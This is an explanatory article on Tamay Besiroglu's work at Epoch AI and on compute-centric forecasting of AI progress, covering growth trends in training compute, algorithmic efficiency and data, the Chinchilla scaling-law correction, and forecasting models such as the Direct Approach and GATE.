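# Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI and the use of compute trends to forecast AI

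## What is compute-centric forecasting, and what was Besiroglu's part in it?

Tamay Besiroglu is an AI researcher and one of the seven founders of Epoch AI, a research group that since 2022 has measured how fast the inputs to AI are growing: computing power ("compute"), data and algorithms. Forecasters, AI companies and governments use its figures. Governments do so partly because some laws now contain compute thresholds, amounts of computing power above which a model's developer takes on legal duties. Epoch's measurements also provide the data for compute-centric forecasting, which predicts AI progress mainly from growth in compute and in how efficiently developers use it.

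Forecasters start from compute largely for practical reasons. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) named compute, data and algorithmic advances as the factors that guide progress in machine learning, and studied compute because it is the easiest to measure. An outsider can estimate the total compute used to train a model from its design, or from which chips trained it and for how long. New ideas have no such natural unit, so forecasters measure them indirectly, by how much compute they save.

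### The terms and the reasoning

The unit of compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model. Epoch counts only the final training run, since developers rarely publish how much compute they used on earlier experiments. Inference compute is the FLOP a trained model uses to answer questions or do tasks. Training and inference compute can partly substitute for each other. According to Epoch AI's *2023 Impact Report*, 10 to 1,000 times more inference compute is about as beneficial as 10 to 100 times more training compute. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, or one of those with the most training compute.

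A compute-centric forecast measures the growth of training compute, multiplies it by the improvement in algorithms, and then translates the product into ability.

Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) now opens with a later estimate that the training compute of frontier models grows by a factor of 4 to 5 each year. Forecasters often express such a rate as a doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. If compute grows by a factor of 5 each year, its doubling time is 12 × ln 2 / ln 5, or 5.2 months.

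Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same performance with less training compute. If a new design matches an old one on a test with half the compute, it is twice as efficient. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute a language model needs to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which means efficiency grew about 2.8-fold a year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference year.

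Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and the compute it uses for training grows 5 times a year. After two years, its newest model uses 25 times as much compute. If its methods also become 3 times more efficient each year, they are 9 times more efficient after two years. Effective compute has therefore grown 15 times a year, or 225 times in total, to 2.25 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. A rival still using the original methods would need that much compute to match the new model.

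The answer depends heavily on the algorithmic figure, which is much less certain than the compute figure. Ho and colleagues gave a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months for the halving time in their preferred model, which is equivalent to a gain of 1.8 to 6.3 times a year. If compute keeps growing 5 times a year, the combined two-year increase could be anywhere from 80 to 1,000 times. The multiplication also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues doubted this, because some tricks that help small models may stop mattering in large ones, and some recent inventions may do little for small models. Their figure also excludes what developers do to a model after its main training, such as fine-tuning or teaching it to reason in steps. Epoch AI estimated that several cheap techniques of this kind each improve a model as much as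 10 to 100 times more training compute would.

So far the forecast has concerned only inputs. The link to results begins with a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of its training data. The best-known one, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here *L* is the error a language model makes in predicting the next fragment of text, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the quantity of training text. *E* is the error that would remain however large *N* and *D* became. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from data. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so more compute allows a larger model, more text or both, and the two fractions shrink.

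The error above the floor shrinks slowly as models and datasets grow. If both exponents were one-third (a value chosen here for easy arithmetic), halving that error would take a model 8 times as large and 8 times as much text, and so 64 times the compute. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, that would take about a year and a half.

Predicting ability from effective compute is the least certain part of the reasoning, because a scaling law predicts only a model's error on text. There is no formula for how low that error must fall before a model can run a laboratory or do a company's accounts. Researchers partly address this with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, and Epoch now combines many of them into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In 2023 Epoch studied how language models' benchmark scores change with compute and judged extrapolation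 from compute a promising way to forecast them.

A forecaster can know the growth rates of compute quite well and still have very little idea when AI will be able to do whole jobs. Epoch AI tried that year to estimate how much compute it would take to train an AI that could substitute for people in most economically useful tasks. Using a method it described as speculative, it arrived at a range of 10<sup>27</sup> to 10<sup>41</sup> effective FLOP, with 2024 as the reference year. The upper limit is a hundred trillion times the lower. If effective compute grew 15-fold a year, it would reach the upper limit about twelve years after the lower. Even that gap understates the uncertainty, because physical compute would have to keep growing fivefold a year, which over twelve years would multiply it by about 240 million. Epoch found that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1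 years, which would supply a factor of only about 50, so the rest would have to come from higher spending.

### What existed before Epoch

Compute-centric forecasting predates Epoch. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, an analysis of 15 machine-learning systems. They found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. It had doubled every 3.4 months, which is more than 11-fold growth a year. They also described how to estimate compute by counting a model's operations from its design or by multiplying the time its chips ran by their speed, and Epoch later adopted both methods.

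The trend was based on only fifteen systems, and the next attempts to extend it gave different results. Sevilla and colleagues recount that a 2019 addendum from OpenAI found a much slower doubling, about every two years, in the decades before 2012. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov added seven newer models and argued that growth had stalled since OpenAI's analysis. The 2020 model that used the most compute, OpenAI's GPT-3, needed only 1.5 times as much as the top model of 2017, the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero. That put the doubling time at more than two years for 2018 to 2020, compared with OpenAI's 3.4 months for 2012 to 2018. Both figures were based on so few models that it was hard to tell whether growth had really slowed or the difference was due to chance in the sample.

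The other main precursor was "biological anchors", a long draft report that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, circulated in 2020. It forecast when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on society as large as the industrial revolution's. Cotra based rough estimates of the compute required on biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood and, at the far extreme, all the computation in the brains of our evolutionary ancestors. She then projected hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency forward to estimate when the training would become affordable.

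Cotra's report already contains all the reasoning of a compute-centric forecast, though its estimate of how much compute is enough is very uncertain. It needed better numbers for the growth of the inputs. In one of Epoch's first publications, Anson Ho, another of its founders, explained the report.

### How Epoch began

The organisation grew out of a data-collection project. In 2021 Jaime Sevilla, then a doctoral student in AI at the University of Aberdeen, and eight others, including Besiroglu, put together a public dataset of the parameters, compute and training data behind important machine-learning models. The work was laborious because authors often left out which hardware they had used or how long training took, and the team sometimes had to guess the chip from the year of publication.

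Six of the nine then wrote *Compute Trends Across Three Eras*, which appeared in February 2022. Each listed a different institution; Besiroglu's was the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They had compute figures for 123 systems going back to 1952 and found that training compute had doubled roughly every six months since about 2010. That was considerably slower than the growth OpenAI had reported and far faster than the stall Lyzhov had described.

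Epoch AI's *2022 impact report* dates the founding to April 2022, two months after the February paper. The launch post, *Announcing Epoch*, names the founders as Sevilla, Besiroglu, Lennart Heim, Pablo Villalobos, Eduardo Infante-Roldán, Marius Hobbhahn and Anson Ho. All but Infante-Roldán had co-written the February paper, so the new organisation was largely an existing group of co-authors. Open Philanthropy, Cotra's employer, funded it with $1.96 million, and Rethink Priorities, a research charity, handled the administration.

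Epoch AI's founders set out to determine when and how transformative AI would arrive. They planned to collect data on trends in machine learning and use it to set the parameters of quantitative forecasting models, which would in turn help them decide which trends to study. Epoch AI's *For press* page now describes the organisation more neutrally, as a nonprofit that tracks AI progress for the public and advocates no policy.

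### Besiroglu's share of the work

Besiroglu was a co-founder and senior researcher, but he did not run Epoch alone or write most of what it published. Epoch AI's *Jaime Sevilla* page lists Sevilla as co-founder and chief executive. In 2023, the staff produced 19 papers, reports, datasets and other outputs, on subjects from chip efficiency to economic growth, and expanded the database to more than 800 systems. Epoch AI's *Acknowledgements* credit both employees and outside collaborators for the database.

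Author lists are a crude guide to who did what, but on the main papers they suggest that Besiroglu had a larger part in the work on algorithmic progress than in the work on compute trends. On *Compute Trends Across Three Eras*, he is fourth of six authors, after Sevilla, Heim and Ho, and Sevilla is the corresponding author. On *Algorithmic progress in language models*, he is joint first author with Ho, out of nine, and is the corresponding author.

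That second paper also built on his earlier work. In 2022 he and Ege Erdil, a colleague at Epoch, published a study of algorithmic progress in computer vision. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance at recognising images halved about every nine months. Ho and colleagues say that they follow this study's approach, applying it to text instead of images. It is hard to tell which of the two men led the study, because Ho and colleagues cite it as Erdil and Besiroglu, while Epoch AI has printed the names the other way round.

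Besiroglu's clearest individual contribution is therefore to the measurement of algorithmic progress. In the worked example above, the factor of 3 comes in good part from his work. The factor of 5 comes from research that began with a paper Sevilla led, to which Besiroglu was one of several contributors.

Besiroglu was still publishing at Epoch in early 2025. In January he and Sevilla signed a statement on OpenAI's role in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. OpenAI had paid Epoch to develop it, which led some observers to doubt Epoch's independence. In March he was third of nine authors on GATE, a model of how AI automation might affect the economy.

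The following month he announced that he was leaving to start Mechanize with Erdil and another Epoch researcher, Matthew Barnett. The company aims to automate all work. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reported that Barnett had already left Epoch and that the other two would stay "for another month or so". Mechanize built simulated workplaces and tests for training AI models, and later focused on software engineering.

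In early August 2026, Business Insider reported that Google was negotiating to license some of Mechanize's technology and hire some of its staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). A second Business Insider report followed on September 12. According to a Chinese summary of it, IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), Google had completed the deal, Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile showed him at Google DeepMind from August, and more than ten Mechanize engineers had also moved there. The widely repeated $1.5 billion figure dates from the negotiations and is not a confirmed final price.

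## How did Epoch measure growth in compute, algorithms and data?

Most of Epoch's estimates start from its public database of AI models, which it created for the 2022 paper on compute trends. By November 2026, the database had grown from 123 systems to more than 3,700, dating back to 1950. Staff record each model's training compute, number of parameters and amount of training data where they can find or estimate them. An automated search looks for new models every week, and staff add others by hand.

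Epoch intends the database to cover models that set a record on a recognised benchmark, collected over 1,000 citations, had a million monthly users or were historically important. Growth rates calculated from it therefore describe prominent models rather than AI research as a whole, and they depend on which models Epoch includes.

### Estimating one model's compute

Some developers publish their training compute. When they do not, Epoch prefers to count the operations:

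$$\text{training compute} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

A token is a fragment of text, about 0.8 of an English word on average. To process one token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which is 2 FLOP. During training the computer must also work backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, and this costs about 4 more. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, so its training took about

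$$6 \times (1.75 \times 10^{11}) \times (3 \times 10^{11}) \approx 3 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

If a developer trains a model on the same text several times, Epoch counts every pass. Some newer models send each token through only part of the network, and for these Epoch counts only the parameters each token uses.

The other main method starts from the hardware:

$$\text{training compute} = \text{chips} \times \text{time} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation}$$

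Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is typically 30 to 50% in large training runs, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation* page uses ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model, as an example. OpenAI reported that training took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on one V100 chip, which has a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second. Epoch assumed 30% utilisation, which gives 8.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, but 50% would have given 1.35 × 10<sup>22</sup>. Because the estimate depends so much on this assumption, Epoch counts operations instead when it has enough information.

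When neither method works for a model, Epoch can roughly estimate its compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows. Epoch advises leaving these estimates out of studies of how scores depend on compute, because using them there would be circular.

Each entry has a confidence label. "Confident" means that Epoch is 90% sure the true value is within a factor of 3, "Likely" means a factor of 10, and "Speculative" a factor of about 30. Epoch labels its figure for GPT-4, 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, "Speculative" because it comes from secondhand reports about the chips and the training time. Taken literally, the label means Epoch is 90% sure the true value is between 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> and 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and the lower limit is only about twice GPT-3's compute.

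Errors this large matter less for a trend than for a single model. Independent errors partly cancel out, and a bias that multiplies every estimate by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. A bias distorts the growth rate only if it changes over time. If Epoch's estimates were right in 2020 but three times too high by 2026, growth that looked like 5 times a year would have been about 4.2 times.

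### How fast has training compute grown?

Sevilla and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each system's compute against its publication date and fitted straight lines. Before 2010, compute doubled about every 20 months, close to the rate in Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. The 20-month figure comes from only 19 systems and could plausibly be between 17 and 29. After 2010, with deep learning (neural networks with many layers), compute doubled every six months.

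The paper also separated out 16 very large models, beginning with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo in late 2015. These models used 10 to 100 times more compute than their contemporaries, and their compute doubled about every ten months. This split could explain why OpenAI had found very fast growth and Lyzhov a stall, since each analysis had fitted a single trend to what may have been two groups. The split is less certain than the change around 2010. The team chose the large models by intuition, justified the choice afterwards with a statistical threshold, and said they were not confident in the distinction.

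In a May 2024 update, which Besiroglu commented on but did not co-write, Epoch AI had three times as many compute estimates. It also defined the frontier more simply, as the ten models with the most training compute at any given time. The growth rate still depended on the choice of models and dates.

| Models | Period | Growth per year (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 times (3.7 to 4.6) |
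| Ten largest | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 times (4.9 to 5.7) |
| Ten largest, without two AlphaGo versions | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2 times (3.6 to 4.9) |
| Ten largest, with them | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3 times (2.8 to 4.1) |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 times (7.4 to 12.2) |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0 times (3.1 to 7.3) |

Language models had an unusually high growth rate of 9.5 times a year because they began small and caught up with the largest models in other fields around 2020. They then grew at about the same pace as the rest. Epoch recommended 4 to 5 times a year as a summary of the overall growth rate.

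As a check, Epoch AI projected forward from GPT-3 in May 2020 to December 2023, when Google announced Gemini Ultra. Growth of 4 to 5 times a year predicts that the largest model would use 4 to 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and Epoch's estimate for Gemini Ultra was 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. This was an easy test, because the growth rates came partly from the models they were used to predict. Using only models from before GPT-3, Epoch found growth of 3.2 to 6.9 times a year, which would have predicted about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

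Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, is a fairer test because it came after the update. The same projection from GPT-3 gives about 4 to 11 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for that date, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. So the trend held for at least another year, although this is only one model and its compute is an estimate.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated on November 5, 2026, estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 each year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Epoch AI now defines frontier models as the top five by compute. For AI models in general since 2010, it attributes most of the growth to higher spending and a smaller part to better hardware.

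### Separating algorithms from scale

Algorithmic progress is harder to measure. A language model from 2023 makes fewer errors than one from 2015 partly because it is larger and was trained on more text, and partly because its algorithms are better.

Erdil and Besiroglu first tackled this problem for ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022). They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. They judged that better algorithms had been roughly as important as additional compute.

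For language, Ho and colleagues began with DeepMind's scaling law, which predicts the same error *L* for any two models with the same number of parameters *N* and the same amount of text *D*, whatever their dates. The team therefore replaced *N* and *D* with "effective" quantities:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N_{\text{eff}}^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}}$$

These grow with the year of publication, *Y*:

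$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{g_N (Y - Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{g_D (Y - Y_0)}$$

Here *Y*<sub>0</sub> is a reference year, and *g<sub>N</sub>* and *g<sub>D</sub>* are the yearly rates at which methods get more out of each parameter and each token. If *g<sub>N</sub>* is positive, a newer model behaves like an older one with more parameters. The researchers fitted the formula to models of many sizes and dates to estimate the effects of scale and both rates of progress together.

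The rates translate into doubling times. Effective parameters double in *T<sub>N</sub>* = ln 2 / *g<sub>N</sub>* years and effective data in *T<sub>D</sub>* = ln 2 / *g<sub>D</sub>*. Because training compute is proportional to *N* × *D*, the growth rates add, and the doubling time for effective compute, *T<sub>C</sub>*, follows from

$$\frac{1}{T_C} = \frac{1}{T_N} + \frac{1}{T_D}$$

To take invented numbers, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8.

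Ho and colleagues collected results for more than 400 models on three standard bodies of text, two from Wikipedia and an older collection called the Penn Treebank. Most results came from about 200 papers, and the team tested 25 models themselves. Only 231 models had all the information needed for the formula. For the main analysis, the team kept at most three models from any paper, which removed about 50 more. They did this because models from the same paper tend to share methods and so are not independent evidence.

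The team also tried around 90 versions of the formula, which differed, for example, in whether each body of text had its own constants and whether progress changed the exponents or multiplied *N* and *D*. They tested each version by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its error from the others. The version they chose predicted almost as well as the best one, but was simpler and gave a single rate of progress for all three bodies of text. It omitted *E*, which the team could not estimate reliably from the data, and its predictions accounted for about 91% of the variation in the left-out results.

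This version produced the estimate of about eight months (8.4). When the team pooled the ten best versions, the median was 7.8 months and the 95% interval widened from 4.5–14.3 months to 1.5–17.6. The wider interval probably better reflects what the study established, since the leading versions scored almost the same in the tests.

More data of the same kind would not remove all of this uncertainty. Developers have tended to introduce better methods and larger models at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate with any regression. The method also counts gains from better training text as algorithmic progress, such as when a developer cleans up its data and needs less of it.

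Even so, the study suggests that scale contributed more than algorithms. Extrapolating their rates, the researchers estimated that better methods between 2014 and 2023 were worth about a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for a little under two-thirds of the combined growth. No comparison within the dataset shows a saving even half as large as the extrapolated 22,000-fold figure.

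A different calculation gave a similar result. The team used Shapley values, a technique from game theory for dividing credit among factors that work together. For each factor, they calculated how much adding it reduced the predicted error, averaged over every order in which the factors could be added. Scaling accounted for 60 to 95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5 to 40%. The largest single advance they measured was the transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all later language models. It was equivalent to about 7 times more compute, or nearly two years of ordinary progress, though the interval runs from 3 to 46 times.

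### How much text is left?

Larger models need more text, and people have written a limited amount. In 2022 and again in 2024, Epoch estimated when developers would run out of it. Pablo Villalobos led both versions of the paper, and Besiroglu was fourth of six authors on both.

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues compared the growth of training datasets with the growth of the stock of text. For text of any quality, they combined five rough models based on figures such as the number of internet users and the size of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This gave a range of 70 trillion to 70,000 trillion words. For high-quality text, they estimated how much exists in books, scientific papers and public computer code, assumed that these would make up 30 to 50% of a good dataset, and arrived at a total of about 9 trillion words.

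The largest datasets already contained about 2 trillion words and were growing by more than 50% a year, while the stock of high-quality text was growing by 4 or 5%. The median date for using up that stock was 2024, and the 90% intervals ended in 2025. But the summary, *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow scaling by 2040 at only about 20%, based on a poll of some of Epoch's staff.

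The second version moved the median to 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) attributed the change mainly to two findings by other researchers. The first was that carefully filtered web pages train models better than curated collections of books and papers. There are far more of these pages, so this raised the estimate of good text fivefold. The second was that models can learn from the same text several times with little loss, which multiplied the estimate by another 2 to 5. Together these findings raise the old estimate of 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion. The new estimate was 300 trillion, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

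To project demand, the team averaged two forecasts. One simply continued the past growth of datasets. The other started from projected compute, *C*, and assumed that developers would use 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that DeepMind had found to make the best use of a given amount of compute. If *D* = 20*N* and *C* = 6*ND*, then

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{20}{6}\,C}$$

A training run of 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, which the team expected in 2028, would therefore need about 400 trillion tokens, roughly the whole stock. But developers often train a smaller model on more text, because smaller models are cheaper to run. If they used 5 times as many tokens per parameter, the text would run out in 2027, and at 100 times it would have run out in 2025. Meta's Llama 3 70B used about 10 times the standard ratio.

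The 2028 median lies well outside the 90% intervals of the first version. Those intervals covered uncertainty about the model's quantities, but the main mistake was in its assumptions about which text is useful and how often a developer can use it. The second forecast could fail in the same way. It is also only about public human text, not AI progress in general, because the authors expected developers to find other sources, such as model-generated text. Besiroglu explained the study to the press and compared the search for data to a "literal gold rush" (Fortune, 2024).

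### Correcting the Chinchilla scaling law

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter comes from the paper in which Hoffmann and colleagues introduced Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model. They estimated the best ratio in three ways. Two agreed with the roughly 20 tokens per parameter that Chinchilla used, but the third, which fitted the scaling-law formula, implied about 70. In forecasts like the one above, a ratio of 70 would mean that a training run with about 3.5 times less compute would use up the same text.

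In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found out what had gone wrong. They did not have DeepMind's data, so they recovered 245 results from a chart in the original paper. Each dot's position gave a model's size and compute, and its colour gave the error. They excluded five outliers, which had very little training text for their size, and refitted the formula. The new fit implied about 20 tokens per parameter, like the other two methods.

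The main cause was that DeepMind's program was set to average the errors over all models instead of summing them, which made it stop searching before it had found the best fit. One of the paper's lead authors later confirmed this. The early stop also explained why DeepMind's confidence intervals were implausibly narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that intervals that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. Separately, the paper had rounded the exponent *β* from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data term of the formula by about 13% for a dataset of 100 billion tokens.

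The new fit raised *β* to 0.37 and the error floor *E* from 1.69 to 1.82. This mattered most to researchers who had used DeepMind's constants in their own work. DeepMind's practical advice was still sound, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later found that it also held under other changes to the analysis. The mistake doesn't affect the 8.4-month estimate for language models either, because Ho and colleagues used only the form of the law and estimated the constants themselves.

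### What Epoch tracks in late 2026

Epoch's dashboard still includes training compute, but most of its headline figures are now about chips, data centres and what models can do. None of the headline figures measures algorithmic progress, the subject Besiroglu worked on most.

The dashboard measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the combined benchmark score. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Non-reasoning models gained only 6 points a year.

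For hardware, the dashboard gives the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, which grew about 6 times in 2023 and has grown 2.5 times a year since 2024. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You published this estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in October 2026, more than a year after Besiroglu announced that he was leaving. A dollar spent on AI chips now buys 49% more performance each year, doubling every 1.7 years. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. A company can build a one-gigawatt site in about two years.

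Epoch AI uses satellite images and permit records to track data centres, which are easier for outsiders to observe than private training runs. It also estimates who owns the world's AI chips and how much computing power each leading developer uses.

If the world's total AI computing power grows at about the same rate as chip sales, 2.5-fold a year, while the compute used in the largest training runs grows 5-fold, those runs' share of the total doubles every year and would be 16 times as large after four years. Epoch AI expects the trends on its dashboard to continue through 2030, but these two cannot both continue indefinitely.

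## Who uses the estimates, and for what?

Many users of Epoch's estimates quote one as background, and an error of a factor of two would matter little to them. Forecasters depend on the figures more, because they calculate dates from them. Governments can use them to work out how many models a rule would cover, and some companies and public bodies pay Epoch to do research for them.

### Figures in public reports

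In its 2025 impact report, Epoch AI (2026) counted 107 notable mentions in the media and in reports that year, about twice as many as in 2024, and 987,000 active website users. Its examples of mentions include a Federal Reserve note on AI competition among advanced economies and the International Energy Agency's report *Energy and AI*. These are Epoch's own figures, from a document in which it also asks for donations. A count of mentions doesn't show whether an author needed Epoch's number or only added it for context.

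Stanford University's annual AI Index depends on Epoch's data. The first chapter of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) takes its list of notable models from Epoch's database. By that count, US organisations released 59 notable models in 2025 and Chinese organisations 35, and companies alone produced 93 of the world's 102. The editors also use Epoch's estimates of training compute, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the size or training time of several of their largest models. They warn that the list is not a complete count. Comparisons between countries could therefore change if Epoch missed models from one country more often than from another. The AI Index is also a client of Epoch and has commissioned work from it on the cost of AI development.

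Policy researchers also use the data. Philip Fox of the KIRA Center told Epoch AI that his team relied heavily on its database of chip clusters to compare Germany's computing capacity with that of other countries in a report. He said the report informed conversations with senior German policymakers.

### Besiroglu's own forecasting models

Besiroglu worked on two models that turn this kind of data into forecasts. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), Barnett and Besiroglu proposed the Direct Approach, a way to estimate how much compute would be enough to train transformative AI. Barnett is the first author and seems to have originated the idea. The paper derives its compute requirement from a scaling law, whereas Cotra had based hers on biology.

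Barnett and Besiroglu assume that if a language model can write scientific papers that an expert cannot tell from real ones, it must be at least as competent as the scientists it imitates. They then ask how much text the model can produce before a judge recognises it as a machine's, and use basic statistics to relate that length to the model's error.

In the scaling law, the floor *E* represents how unpredictable human text is in itself. The gap between a model's error *L* and this floor therefore measures how far the model's text differs from human text, per token. An ideal judge starts out undecided, and each token moves the logarithm of the judge's odds by *L* − *E* on average. A human judge learns more slowly, by some factor *s*. Leaving out a correction for the judge's mistakes, the number of tokens *k* that the judge needs to reach confidence *γ* is

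$$k \approx \frac{s \, \ln\!\left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)}{L - E}$$

For 90% confidence, the logarithm is about 2.2. If the gap is 0.1 and people are 50 times slower than the ideal judge, the model can write about 1,100 tokens before a person catches it. To reach 5,500 tokens, roughly the length of an average scientific paper, the gap has to shrink to 0.02. Shrinking it fivefold takes about 36,000 times more compute, given the exponents DeepMind published in 2022.

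The method gives an upper bound because a model can be good at a task without doing it as a person would. A Go program, for example, can play very well in a style that no expert would mistake for a human's. The bound still assumes that the scaling law holds at many times the compute anyone has tried. The two other main inputs, *k* and *s*, were guesses from a poll of Epoch's staff, who put *k* between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens and *s* between about 10 and 290. Barnett and Besiroglu suggested measuring *s* by having volunteers reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person had written it.

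The Direct Approach also used DeepMind's value of 0.28 for the exponent *β*, which Besiroglu and colleagues corrected to 0.37 in 2024. With only that exponent changed, the fivefold reduction in the example takes about 8,800 times more compute, instead of 36,000 times. The original model therefore probably overstated the compute requirement, at least on this point.

Epoch AI turned the requirement into dates by projecting spending, chip performance and algorithmic efficiency. Two of these projections drew on work Besiroglu had co-written, a study of chip performance with Marius Hobbhahn and the study of computer vision with Erdil. In May 2023 the default settings gave a median date of 2036 for transformative AI. By early 2024 the median was 2029, with a 57% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2030 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive before 2084. In the meantime, Epoch had assumed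 faster growth in spending and algorithmic efficiency, and had lowered the compute requirement because the original figure was an upper bound. Epoch described the results as an illustration of what extrapolation implies, not as the authors' overall view.

The other model, GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), extends the forecast to the whole economy. According to Epoch AI, Erdil started the project and built the prototype, while Besiroglu coordinated it and contributed to the writing.

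The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes three linked parts. Investment pays for chips and research, which increase effective compute. Some of this compute trains larger AI models, which can do more of the economy's tasks, and the rest runs those models as "digital workers". Their output makes the economy larger, which allows more investment in AI. An imaginary planner decides how much to invest to maximize people's consumption over time.

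The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch, explained that this can speed up growth because AI turns labour into something an economy can accumulate through investment, as it does machines. The tasks that still need people are the main thing slowing growth, because other tasks depend on them.

This brake is weaker in the model than its authors expected. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) reported that with the default settings, annual growth can pass 20% when AI can do only 30% of tasks. The world economy normally grows about 3% a year. They then included three more obstacles: uncertain investors, developers who capture only part of the value of their research, and workers who cannot move to new jobs. Growth was still 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks.

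Potlogea and Ho acknowledged that the model's near-term figures are not believable. The model put the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output, and predicted that the economy would grow 23% in 2027. They called that growth rate extremely unlikely and could not fully explain why actual investment was so much lower. Allowing for investors' uncertainty and for the value that developers fail to capture reduced the initial investment only to about 15% of world output.

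One likely reason is the model's assumption, acknowledged in Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) announcement, that AI can replace people at every task without extra equipment such as robots. The model also leaves out progress in other technologies, and including it would make growth faster still. Epoch recommends reading the results as a description of how investment, automation and growth interact. Potlogea and Ho were similarly cautious, concluding that it is hard to be confident either that explosive growth is impossible or that it is certain.

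### AI 2027 and other forecasts

Other forecasters have used Epoch's figures in their models. AI 2027 is a scenario of very rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. One of its supplements, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), uses Epoch's estimate that AI chips become 1.35 times more efficient each year. Dean multiplied this by his own forecast that chip production would grow 1.65 times a year, and found that the world's AI compute would grow about 2.25 times a year. He expected the leading company's share to rise by half each year, so its compute would grow 3.4 times a year. Dean also compared his estimates of how many chips the largest technology companies owned with Epoch's, which had wide ranges. Epoch estimated that Google and Amazon each had the equivalent of 400,000 to 1.4 million Nvidia H100s at the start of 2024.

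The scenario's dates come mostly from other work. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. Their simpler model extended a trend that the research group METR had found in the length of the tasks AI can complete, and gave a median of 2027. After allowing for influences outside their models, Jurkovic's median was 2028, Lifland's was 2030 and that of three professional forecasters was 2033. In May 2025 Lifland revised the models in response to feedback, which moved his median from 2027 to 2029 in one model and from 2028 to 2030 in the other.

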